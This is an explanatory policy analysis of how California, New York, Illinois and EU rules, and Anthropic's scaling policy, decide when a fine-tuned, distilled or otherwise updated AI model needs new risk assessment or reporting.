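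Suppose these rules had applied to the company with the January model and the June update, and its extra reinforcement learning had stayed below 3 × 10^25 operations. The June version would have been a derivative, and adding the command line alone would have been enough to make it one. The company wouldn't have had to file a new statement of compliance, because the one for the January model also covered derivatives. The rules would still have barred it from releasing the June version if the new tools created an unreasonable risk.

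It's less clear whether the company would have had to repeat its tests in June. Before releasing a derivative, a developer had to assess whether "the covered model" could cause critical harm. The company could have argued that its January assessment already met this requirement. But relying on old results would have been risky, because the ban on unreasonable risk applied to the derivative itself. The bill also required yearly re-evaluation and yearly outside audits, so an untested update would eventually have come up for review.

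### How the test changed between drafts

Early versions of the bill had no comparable threshold. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (April 2024) summarised a draft in which a model's hazardous capabilities included those that outside experts could bring out only by fine-tuning it. Under this draft, some developers also had to place reasonable requirements on anyone who built derivative models. The summary mentions no amount of fine-tuning after which responsibility passed to the modifier. In thezvi's view, a company that published a model's weights could have been fully liable for unrelated models that others later trained on top of them.

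The June draft solved this with a relative threshold much like the EU's. A model no longer counted as a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the original's training compute. An original developer that gave others access to a model they could fine-tune also had to give them the information needed to tell whether they had passed 25%. The EU has no such disclosure duty, and it sets a much lower fallback threshold for modifiers who don't know the original compute.

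The 25% test lasted only a few weeks. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, shows the test struck out and replaced by a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, with no minimum cost. This raised the threshold from 25% to 30% of the original training compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, but lowered it below 25% for models trained with more than 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

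The same amendments closed a loophole. Earlier drafts exempted derivatives from most duties without requiring that someone other than the original developer own the derivative. A developer could have copied its own model to different hardware, called the copy a derivative and claimed the exemption.

The committee had doubts about its own threshold, which would make the original developer responsible for changes involving almost a third of the original compute. It wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many. The comparison shows that fine-tuning far below the threshold can change a model's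 behaviour, but not that it makes the model dangerous, since the change may be as harmless as a new tone of voice.

By August, the legislature had added the $10 million condition and softened developers' obligations. The June text required "reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor its derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk, while the final text required "reasonable care" to avoid producing such models. This matters particularly for modifications, because a developer can take care over how strangers might change its model, for instance by trying the likely changes itself, but would find it much harder to give assurance about the results.

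### A fixed amount compared with a share

SB 1047 and the EU's one-third rule can lead to opposite results for the same modification. Suppose a company uses 4 × 10^25 operations to modify a covered model that was trained with 2 × 10^26. That is 20% of the original compute, which is below the EU's threshold. Under SB 1047, the company would have made a new covered model, because it used more than 3 × 10^25 operations and spent about $56 million at $2 an hour.

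If a company adds 2 × 10^25 operations to a model that was trained with 5 × 10^25, it has used 40% of the original compute and ordinarily becomes a provider in the EU. SB 1047 would not have applied, because the original model was too small to be a covered model.

The two thresholds are equal when the original model took 9 × 10^25 operations, since a third of that is 3 × 10^25. Every model SB 1047 covered took more compute than that, so the bill was stricter on modifiers than the EU rule whenever compute was the deciding condition. The difference grows with the original model's compute. For an original that took 5 × 10^26 operations, SB 1047's threshold was 6% of the original compute, compared with a third under the EU rule.

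A fixed threshold is easier for modifiers to use because they have to know whether the original is a covered model, but not exactly how much compute went into it. However, the threshold becomes a smaller share of the original's training compute as models grow, so a state agency would have had to keep raising it to stop routine updates of the largest models from counting as new models.

Neither threshold is low enough to cover a company that removes a model's refusals with a cheap fine-tuning run. But SB 1047 would have required the original developer to consider that possibility before releasing the model.

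### The dispute over open weights

That allocation of responsibility caused much of the opposition to the bill, because a developer that publishes its weights loses control of them. The California Chamber of Commerce, which the Assembly committee quoted at length, argued that developers might be liable for uses they could not control and would be less able to release models openly. It said the person who intended the harm should be liable, since a developer could not foresee or block every harmful use.

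The Chamber was writing about an earlier draft. The June amendments addressed part of its objection by limiting shutdown duties to copies under the developer's control, a limit the section-by-section summary stresses. The summary adds that anyone who fine-tuned a model with less than $10 million of compute had no obligations under the bill. It also says that existing negligence law already requires everyone to take the same "reasonable care."

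Thezvi replied more directly that if any fine-tuning at all ended the original developer's responsibility, open models would in effect have no rules, because a developer could add safeguards that anyone could trivially undo. A company could publish a model that refused to help with weapons, and if someone removed the refusals the next day, the company could say that the dangerous version was no longer its model.

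This is a good argument for making the original developer test a version without refusals before it publishes the weights. Removing refusals is an obvious modification, so the developer doesn't need to foresee every possible one to run that test. The Chamber's objection is stronger for modifications that take real skill and money. A company that spends $30 million on specialised training data might give a model abilities that its original developer had no practical way to test for. At $2 an hour, that run would still have fallen below the compute threshold.

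The bill gave the original developer some protection in such cases. It excluded harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. A court could also have found that the developer took reasonable care even though a derivative later caused harm. But the bill voided contract terms, including licence terms, that passed the developer's liability on to modifiers.

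The Chamber was right that the bill could hinder open release, and for some models the bill would have prevented it. If a model had a dangerous ability that only its refusal training held back, the developer would have had trouble showing that publishing the weights posed no unreasonable risk. The disagreement was about whether a state should allow anyone to publish the weights of such a model.

### The veto and small models

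In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a "false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

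The point about small models applies to SB 1047's fine-tuning test, which only covered modifications of models that were already very large. A company could have taken a model trained with just under 10^26 operations, fine-tuned it intensively on virology and released it with no duties under the bill. But Newsom's message doesn't mention fine-tuning or derivatives. The bill dealt with small changes through its derivative rules, which kept a large model covered after a cheap modification.

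Newsom preferred rules based on evidence about the actual risks of AI systems. He did not say how a law could identify risky models without first requiring someone to test them. Compute thresholds are attractive mainly because they don't require such testing. The law he signed a year later kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed.

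### SB 53 and "substantially modified"

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill dropped several of SB 1047's most disputed provisions, including the shutdown requirement, the duties before training and the annual audits. It also dropped the category of derivatives and the fine-tuning test.

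The remaining obligation is mostly to publish. AGORA's online archive of AI laws and policies includes the statute's wording in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations.

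The basic report includes the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A "large frontier developer", one whose group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can put all of this in the system card or model card it publishes with a release.

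SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". It requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes how the developer "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Developers have since written their own definitions. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified versions, but they don't need a framework, so they don't have to explain how they decide which versions qualify.

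The phrase "substantially modified" is broad enough to include changes that a compute threshold would miss. The law defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers outputs from its inputs, which could include more than the weights. A developer could reasonably count a new set of tools or the removal of an important filter as a substantial modification. But the law sets no minimum standard for these criteria, so another developer could publish one that mentions only large new training runs.

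This flexibility has advantages. A legislature would struggle to write a definition that still worked after two years of technical change, and a developer knows best what its updates do. Publishing the criteria also lets outsiders compare them across companies and object to weak ones. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so it can't quietly loosen its definition to suit a particular release.

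But each company writes its own criterion, including a company that would rather not report an update. Even a strict criterion does not directly require new tests. The report has to summarise the assessments the developer carried out under its framework, and the framework largely determines which assessments those are. The law does require the developer to follow its published framework, including its account of how it reviews assessments before deciding to deploy a model. A developer would therefore have to run new tests for every substantial modification only if its framework promised them.

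The reporting duty also depends on deployment, which means making a model available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A version that stays inside the company needs no transparency report, however much the company has changed it. But a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

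California's main review process may not address the phrase "substantially modified". The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" as the definitions to be reviewed each year, but not "substantially modified". The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether people outside a company can verify a definition and whether a developer can tell before training if it will be covered. Both considerations favour compute figures over measures of capability.

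### How later training counts towards 10^26

Under SB 53, a model's total training compute includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later gives it 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the updated version is a frontier model. The company then needs a transparency report to deploy it, although the original needed none.

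The count applies to each version separately. If the same company also made a customer-service version by adding 10^24 operations to the original, that version would stay below 10^26. The company would have to report on one version but not the other, even though they share more than 80% of their training.

SB 53 is much less specific than the EU guidelines about which operations count. It includes "computing for" reinforcement learning, which can naturally be read to cover both generating the model's attempts and updating its weights. It doesn't mention synthetic data, discarded samples or merged models. Two developers close to the 10^26 threshold could therefore reach different but defensible totals for the same work.

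### Changes made by someone else

*More on SB 53*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control, pointed out while the legislature was considering the bill that it didn't specify whose modifications counted. If someone else substantially modified a model, the original developer might have to update its transparency report without knowing what had changed, or even that anything had. The post proposed adding a sentence saying that modifications by unaffiliated third parties create no new reporting duties for the original developer. The enacted provision on transparency reports contains no such sentence.

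The worry is probably overstated. The duty arises when a frontier developer deploys a modified version. If someone else modifies a company's published weights and releases the result independently, the company hasn't deployed that version.

Fine-tuning through an API is a harder case because the original provider makes the changed model available from its own servers, which looks a lot like deploying it. If the changed model were substantially modified, the provider might have to report on a model it built for a single customer. The missing sentence would have helped more here than with published weights, but a court would still have had to decide whether the customer or the provider made the modification.

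Out of Control says a downstream modifier has no duties of its own, because a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations of compute. A reader replied that the total expressly includes the original training run, so someone who fine-tunes a frontier model might have to count that run's compute.

The wording allows both readings, but the first fits the law as a whole better. Under the second, a student who downloaded a frontier model and fine-tuned it for an afternoon could become a frontier developer, even though the legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The drawback of the first reading is that a large company can heavily modify someone else's frontier model without having to file a report, as long as its own training stays below 10^26 operations.

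The table applies the three tests to a company that modifies another company's model. It uses the first reading of SB 53 and assumes compute costs of $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation.

| Original compute | Added compute | Share | SB 1047: new covered model? | EU: modifier becomes a provider? | SB 53: modifier must report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 20% | Yes | No | No |
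| 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 40% | No | Yes | No |
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 22% | No | No | No |
| 3 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 40% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the third row, training the final model took more than 10^26 operations in total. If the original developer had done all the training, it would have had to report under SB 53. Because two companies split the training, probably neither has to report.

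### New York's lost distillation clause

New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, a kind of derivative model that SB 53 does not mention. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the act defined a frontier model as either one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one made by knowledge distillation from such a model. For distilled models, the developer had to have spent at least $5 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

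Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and the amendment containing those changes became law in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed both the distillation clause and the dollar threshold for frontier models.

The original clause would have covered models far below the ordinary compute threshold of 10^26 operations. At $2 per H100-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of that threshold. But the original act applied only to large developers, which Cooley describes as those that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling someone else's model, and little on anything else, would not have been covered. The clause therefore mattered mainly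 for the smaller, cheaper versions that large developers distil from their own leading models.

A big developer can now distil such a version in New York without making a new frontier model, unless the distillation itself takes more than 10^26 operations. The EU also excludes the parent model's training from a distilled model's compute. SB 53 probably does too, since training new weights on another model's outputs doesn't modify that model. A developer could still treat a distilled version as a substantially modified version of its parent, but nothing in SB 53 clearly requires it to.

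The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says that California's text replaced much of the original act and that the final act covers the same models as California's. So updates to those models will probably face much the same test in both states. The amendment also replaced the spending test for large developers with California's $500 million revenue threshold.

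### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It requires a transparency report before a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It also requires annual audits by independent third parties, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first such mandate for frontier models.

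For modified models, the annual audit adds a trigger based on elapsed time. Even if a developer decides that none of its updates that year was substantial, an outside auditor will still check its safety practices. The auditor could ask whether the developer applied its own criterion honestly, and could compare the versions from the start and end of the year. The audit would be less useful if auditors only checked whether the paperwork matched the framework, because a developer with a weak criterion could still pass.

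The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit obligations begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm considers the three states' laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, because developers of the most advanced models operate across the country. If so, the criteria developers write for "substantially modified" will matter well beyond California.

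Another Illinois bill, *SB3444*, would waive certain duties for a frontier model if the developer does not reasonably foresee any "material difference" in capabilities or critical-harm risks between that model and one it has already evaluated. The duties therefore apply by default, whereas under SB 53 an update to an existing model needs no new report unless the change is substantial.

The developer still makes the first judgement under SB3444, but the word "reasonably" gives a court a standard for reviewing it, and the comparison is with a model the developer has tested. The bill's wording also focuses on changes in capability and risk, regardless of their cost. Its weakness is that it depends on what the developer foresees, which may be little if the developer does little testing.

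### Enforcing an undefined phrase

California's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Illinois also leaves enforcement to its Attorney General, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

In California, the simplest case over a modified model would be against a large developer that broke its own rule. If its framework says that a certain gain on a cyberattack test makes a version substantially modified, and the developer releases such a version without a report, it has broken both the framework and the reporting duty. A case against a developer with a very narrow criterion for substantial modification would be harder. SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it decides, but doesn't say that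 its decision is final. The Attorney General could therefore argue that a version was substantially modified in the ordinary sense, whatever the framework said. The developer would reply that the legislature had left the definition to it.

Either case would require evidence of what had changed, and the company holds most of that evidence. An employee who had seen the test results before and after an update would know far more about the change than the Attorney General. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, so the first sign of an undisclosed modification could well come from one of them.

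## When a provider updates its own model under the EU Code of Practice

In the EU, a company that updates its own model doesn't make a new one, however much compute it adds. The European Commission treats the large pre-training run, the main run on general data that builds the model's broad abilities, as the start of a model's lifecycle. Everything the company then does to the model, before or after release, belongs to that lifecycle, as does work that someone else does on its behalf. The Commission chose this broad reading because developers distil, quantise and merge their models, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

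On this reading, a company that runs pre-training again from scratch has a new model, even if it keeps the old name. Reinforcement learning on an existing model doesn't create a new one, even if it uses as much compute as pre-training did and the company sells the result under a new name. Distilled versions are harder to classify. The Commission mentions distillation as one of the ways a provider develops a model, but a developer may train a distilled model from scratch, which is much like a separate pre-training run.

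Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce those risks continuously for the model's whole life, so whether an update needs a new assessment depends on whether the last one still holds. Without this duty, a provider could have argued that under the same-model rule it only had to assess the model once, before its first release, because the AI Act defines "placing on the market" as the first time a company makes a model available in the EU.

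Updates can also matter for a model that was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP but that the Commission has agreed not to classify as posing systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse it. For example, a provider that persuaded the Commission by citing weak benchmark results would probably have to notify it again if further training improved them substantially.

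### Light evaluations at trigger points

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) provides most of the practical detail. The Code is voluntary. A provider that signs and follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act, although following it isn't conclusive proof. The chapter covers models and not the systems that companies build around them. But its glossary counts versions with different tools or safeguards as versions of the same model, so changing those can trigger the provider's duties again.

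Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework explaining how it will assess and limit systemic risk. The framework must describe and justify the company's "trigger points", the moments at which it will run lighter evaluations. Under Measure 1.2, the company can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances (what the model's surroundings allow it to do, for example by giving it tools). These evaluations can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigour, staffing or outside involvement. Depending on the results, the company tests more widely or more deeply, or repeats the full assessment.

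METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote a template with a fairly dense set of trigger points. In its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), an imaginary developer runs light evaluations each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data) doubles. The developer also runs them after each phase of post-training, before giving the model new tools, before giving new teams access, before using the model for important internal work, and when benchmarks show new abilities. METR doesn't recommend the template as sufficient for safety, and it left the justification for these trigger points blank for developers to fill in, although the Code requires one.

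These triggers overlap, so one can cover an update that another misses. An update that adds 30% to effective compute is too small to trigger the doubling rule, but the company would still test it after that phase of post-training. Three such updates in a row would also trigger the doubling rule, because 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 is about 2.2.

### When the full assessment comes back

In the full assessment, the provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; humans losing control of a model; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The provider then explains in a Model Report for the AI Office why the risks are acceptable, and lists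 foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

A signatory must do all this before it first releases a model. Under Measure 7.6, it must repeat the assessment and update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its explanation. The Code gives these examples:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has come about.
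- The model's capabilities, propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more inference compute.
- People's use of the model, or the systems they have built it into, have changed or will change materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
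- New developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, or have materially improved the best evaluation methods.

Some of these can happen without the provider changing the model. For example, a much better test of virology skills might be enough to reopen the assessment of a model that has stayed the same since release.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives a narrower list of occasions for repeating the full assessment, made up only of the conditions in the report and changes in use. The likely cause is a misreading. The Code refers to the "first and third paragraph" of Measure 7.6, which contain all the examples above and a six-monthly rule. A developer that relied on the overview could wrongly conclude that further post-training never requires a new assessment by itself.

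If the provider has deliberately changed the model and wants to release the change, it must finish the full assessment and update the report before release. Otherwise, it must do both within a "reasonable" time after learning of the problem. It can reuse any part of the earlier assessment that is still appropriate, and how much it reuses largely determines how long the new assessment takes. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so a developer that ships a new version every month couldn't easily rerun every test each time.

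The Code doesn't require the AI Office to approve an update. The provider gives the Office the new report within five business days of approving it internally. The provider can delay this by up to 15 business days if the Office believes it is acting in good faith and it sends an interim report straight away. The Office may therefore read the full report on an update after the public has started using the updated model.

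An update can also give the provider new duties. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if at least one model with published weights is more capable. Once an update makes the model as capable as the best model with published weights, the provider has to start protecting it against theft to the Code's standard.

Providers can reduce the number of new assessments by planning ahead. The Model Report must describe how the provider intends to develop the model over the next six months, and the decision that the risks are acceptable must include a safety margin for later gains in capability. If the margin in the January report was large enough to cover a planned round of reinforcement learning, the June version might not undermine that report. The provider would partly be guessing at the size of the margin, because there is no known upper limit on the effects of fine-tuning.

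### The six-month update

If a model is among a provider's most capable on the market, the provider must also repeat the full assessment and send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this in three cases:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report.
- The provider will release a more capable model in less than a month.
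- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk.

The exception for unchanged models omits the word "materially", so it applies only if nothing has changed. A provider can decide that five small updates were each immaterial and file nothing for any of them, but after six months it can't use this exception. The six-monthly rule is therefore the Code's main protection against small changes that add up. It doesn't cover a provider's older or cheaper models, which may have more users than its best one.

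Under the exception for upcoming releases, a provider that expects to launch a successor in three weeks can skip the update. The Code doesn't specify what happens if the launch is delayed. Presumably the provider must then complete the update, but it might be able to postpone the launch several times before anyone objected.

### The "similarly safe or safer" route

Suppose a provider releases a cheaper version of a fully assessed model, and the new version is slightly worse at everything. Paying outside experts to test it for bioweapons skills would take up scarce testers' time and probably reveal little. The Code lets the provider show instead that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The provider makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk. The comparison is between individual versions, so an earlier version of the same model can apparently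 serve as the reference for an update.

To be a safe reference, a model must either have been on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025 or have completed the full assessment. In the second case, the provider must have found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have received the Model Report. The provider must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a provider's own models, and for another company's model if the provider has everything needed to assess it fully, including the weights. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

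The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- After identifying the model's risks, the provider foresees no materially different scenario in which harm could occur.
- The model's scores on relevant light benchmarks are all no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
- The provider knows of no difference, for instance in architecture, tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

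The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. It must build in a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement error, and justify its conclusion in the Model Report.

If the new model qualifies, the provider can skip outside evaluation for that risk before release and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report.

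The Code doesn't expressly waive the provider's own evaluations. The August 2025 version of METR's template is more lenient and lets the developer run lighter evaluations that focus on confirming that the model remains within established bounds. A provider could defend these lighter evaluations because the Code allows it to reuse earlier work. The Code also refers to parts of the full assessment that a provider may have "exempted and/or reduced" under this route, but doesn't list them.

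A reference model can lose its status, for instance if an incident shows that its risks were never acceptable. The provider then has six months to find another reference or complete everything it skipped for the newer model. That is a long time for a model that has lost much of the evidence for its safety, but the provider can't simply wait. The Code treats the two models as "similar", so a serious incident involving the reference is also a ground for updating the newer model's report. If the provider no longer considers the newer model's risks acceptable, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

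### New tools on unchanged weights

Suppose the company with the January model doesn't change the weights in June and only connects the browser and the command line. Its own trigger points determine whether it runs a light evaluation. METR's set includes new tools, so they would trigger one, but they wouldn't if the company had defined its triggers only by training compute and calendar dates.

The company must still consider whether the tools undermine the argument in its January report that the model gets stuck early in a cyberattack. That depends on how the company tested the model in January. The Code requires testers to match the tools that the company has planned or considered for the model, and to match likely attackers' skill at drawing out its abilities. The argument may still hold if the January testers gave the model a command line and it got stuck anyway, but probably not if they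 only asked it written questions.

Suppose they gave it no tools, and a quick test in June shows that the model now completes 11 of 40 practice attacks, up from 4. The company would have trouble calling that change immaterial. It has to redo the cyberattack part of its assessment before it releases the tools in the EU. It can probably reuse most of its work on manipulation, but it should check whether a browser makes the model more useful to someone planning a biological attack.

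The company might try to use the January version as a safe reference. The two versions have the same weights, so they should score about the same on a benchmark of written questions that don't call for tools, which would meet the benchmark condition. The comparison would still fail because the company knows of a difference in tools that could foreseeably increase the risk.

If a customer had connected the command line instead, the company would have made no deliberate change. The customer's work would count as a change in how people use the model, and the company would have a reasonable time to update its report after learning of it. The danger could be the same, but people might already be using the new tools by the time the company assessed them.

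### Who decides what is material

Most of these rules depend on the word "materially", and the provider is the first to apply it. The Code refers to "reasonable grounds", so the standard is partly objective. A provider that ignored obvious test results would break the Code even if it sincerely thought the change was minor.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the AI Office enforces rules whose key terms providers partly define for themselves. Providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose that these were choices. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

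Companies that have signed the Code must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. But a provider that considers an update immaterial files nothing at the time, so the Office may not know to ask about it until the next six-monthly report.

### Old references and light benchmarks

A model released before 10 July 2025 can be a safe reference without having gone through the full assessment. Some such exemption was practical because no model could have completed the Code's process by the day the Code came out.

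A model can count as "safe" here because of its safeguards, even if it may have dangerous abilities. According to METR's template, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, as a model that may have reached a threshold for biological risk, and added safeguards to match. Anthropic released the model in May 2025, so it could be a reference for that risk. A new model with the same abilities would be similarly safe only if its safeguards were about as good.

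Old references will matter less for the most capable models, which usually score higher than any model from mid-2025. The references could stay useful longer for a company that releases small, cheap models.

The benchmark condition is very hard to meet if read literally. Suppose a new model and the reference model are equally capable, and the provider compares them on ten benchmarks with independent random errors. The new model has about a one in two chance of scoring no higher on each benchmark, so its chance of doing so on all ten is about 1 in 1,000. Whether a model meets the condition therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as a "negligible" margin of error, which the Code doesn't quantify. Unlike this allowance, the required safety margin makes the condition harder to meet, because a provider that is unsure of its measurements should want the new model to score clearly below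 the reference.

Light benchmarks can also miss the ability that matters, as the example with new tools shows. METR notes that benchmark scores do not map clearly onto a model's capacity for real-world harm. The condition on known differences helps only if the provider knows about the relevant difference, and even thorough evaluations may fail to detect a small gain.

### Chains of small steps

A provider might compare version B with the fully assessed version A, then C with B, then D with C. If each comparison misses a real gain of 2%, the gains compound to about 22% after ten steps. Comparing every version with A would limit the total undetected gain to roughly what a single comparison can miss.

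The Code does not expressly allow or forbid such chains. The best argument against them is that any reference released since the Code's publication must have completed the full assessment. A provider whose reference loses its status must complete the parts it skipped, which implies that a model on this route hasn't completed the full assessment. On this reading, B could not be a reference for C. A provider could reply that B completed the assessment in the form the Code requires for such models, and that the AI Office has B's Model Report. The argument against chains is stronger, partly because the Code's recitals call for interpreting it to serve the goal of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

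If chains were allowed, they could do more damage than expected from the arithmetic alone, because a model that is similarly safe for every risk is exempt from the six-monthly update. That update would otherwise be the best chance to catch the accumulated gain.

### Signatories and practice in 2026

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In addition, xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is relevant only to the few providers with systemic-risk models.

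According to *AI Act*, an article by the law firm UGGC Avocats, Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, and the Commission had promised stricter checks on companies that don't sign. These companies still have to assess systemic risk continuously, but they aren't bound by the Code's rules on Model Reports and must show compliance in some other way.

How providers apply these rules to particular updates is mostly hidden from the public. In July, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. Signatories send full Model Reports to the AI Office but only have to publish summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The "similarly safe or safer" route removes that duty, so the public may learn least about the updates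 that outside experts haven't tested.

The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), an article in the German trade press, describes the taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026. The AI Office said there that, as part of their monitoring after release, providers can analyse how people use a model, and that the findings feed into the risk assessment. Such data could reveal changes that a provider's trigger points miss, such as customers connecting a model to new tools.

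The Office also wants companies to use "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Under such a clause, a company judges its model by how much risk it adds beyond what other available models already pose. The "similarly safe or safer" route also relies on comparison with an existing model, so the Office may well examine it just as strictly.

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce those risks. The Office has also opened a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models.

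Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies, according to Martino Lena. If a company decided that an update was immaterial, the team could question that decision before the release.

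## How AI developers decide that a successor is notably more capable

Before any law required them to, the largest AI companies wrote voluntary safety policies with criteria for when a new version of a model had to be tested again for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's criteria have the best-documented history. The company started with a numerical rule in 2023, loosened it in 2024 and replaced it in 2026 with a judgement and a reporting schedule.

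### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the original promise to evaluate models "after every 4x jump in effective compute", even during training. Anthropic also promised to evaluate them every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools.

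The fourfold interval came with a sixfold buffer between the tested model and the capability threshold. If tests show that a model would need at least six times its effective compute to reach a threshold, its effective compute can grow fourfold before the next test and the model would still need at least a further 1.5-fold increase to get there. Without a buffer, the interval offers much less protection, because a model that needs only a doubling to reach the threshold would pass it before the next test.

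Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions of this kind. It replaced the buffer with informal forecasts of how much further training and better elicitation would raise test results before the next round. (Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for instance through better prompts, tools or fine-tuning.)

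The same revision lengthened the three-month interval to six. The rule then stayed much the same until 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company first makes a preliminary assessment of whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last model that went through a comprehensive assessment. Either of two things is enough:

- The model does notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, which Anthropic defines as a fourfold or greater increase in effective compute.
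- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods have accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, can also order a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. If a model falls below the standard, "no further testing is necessary".

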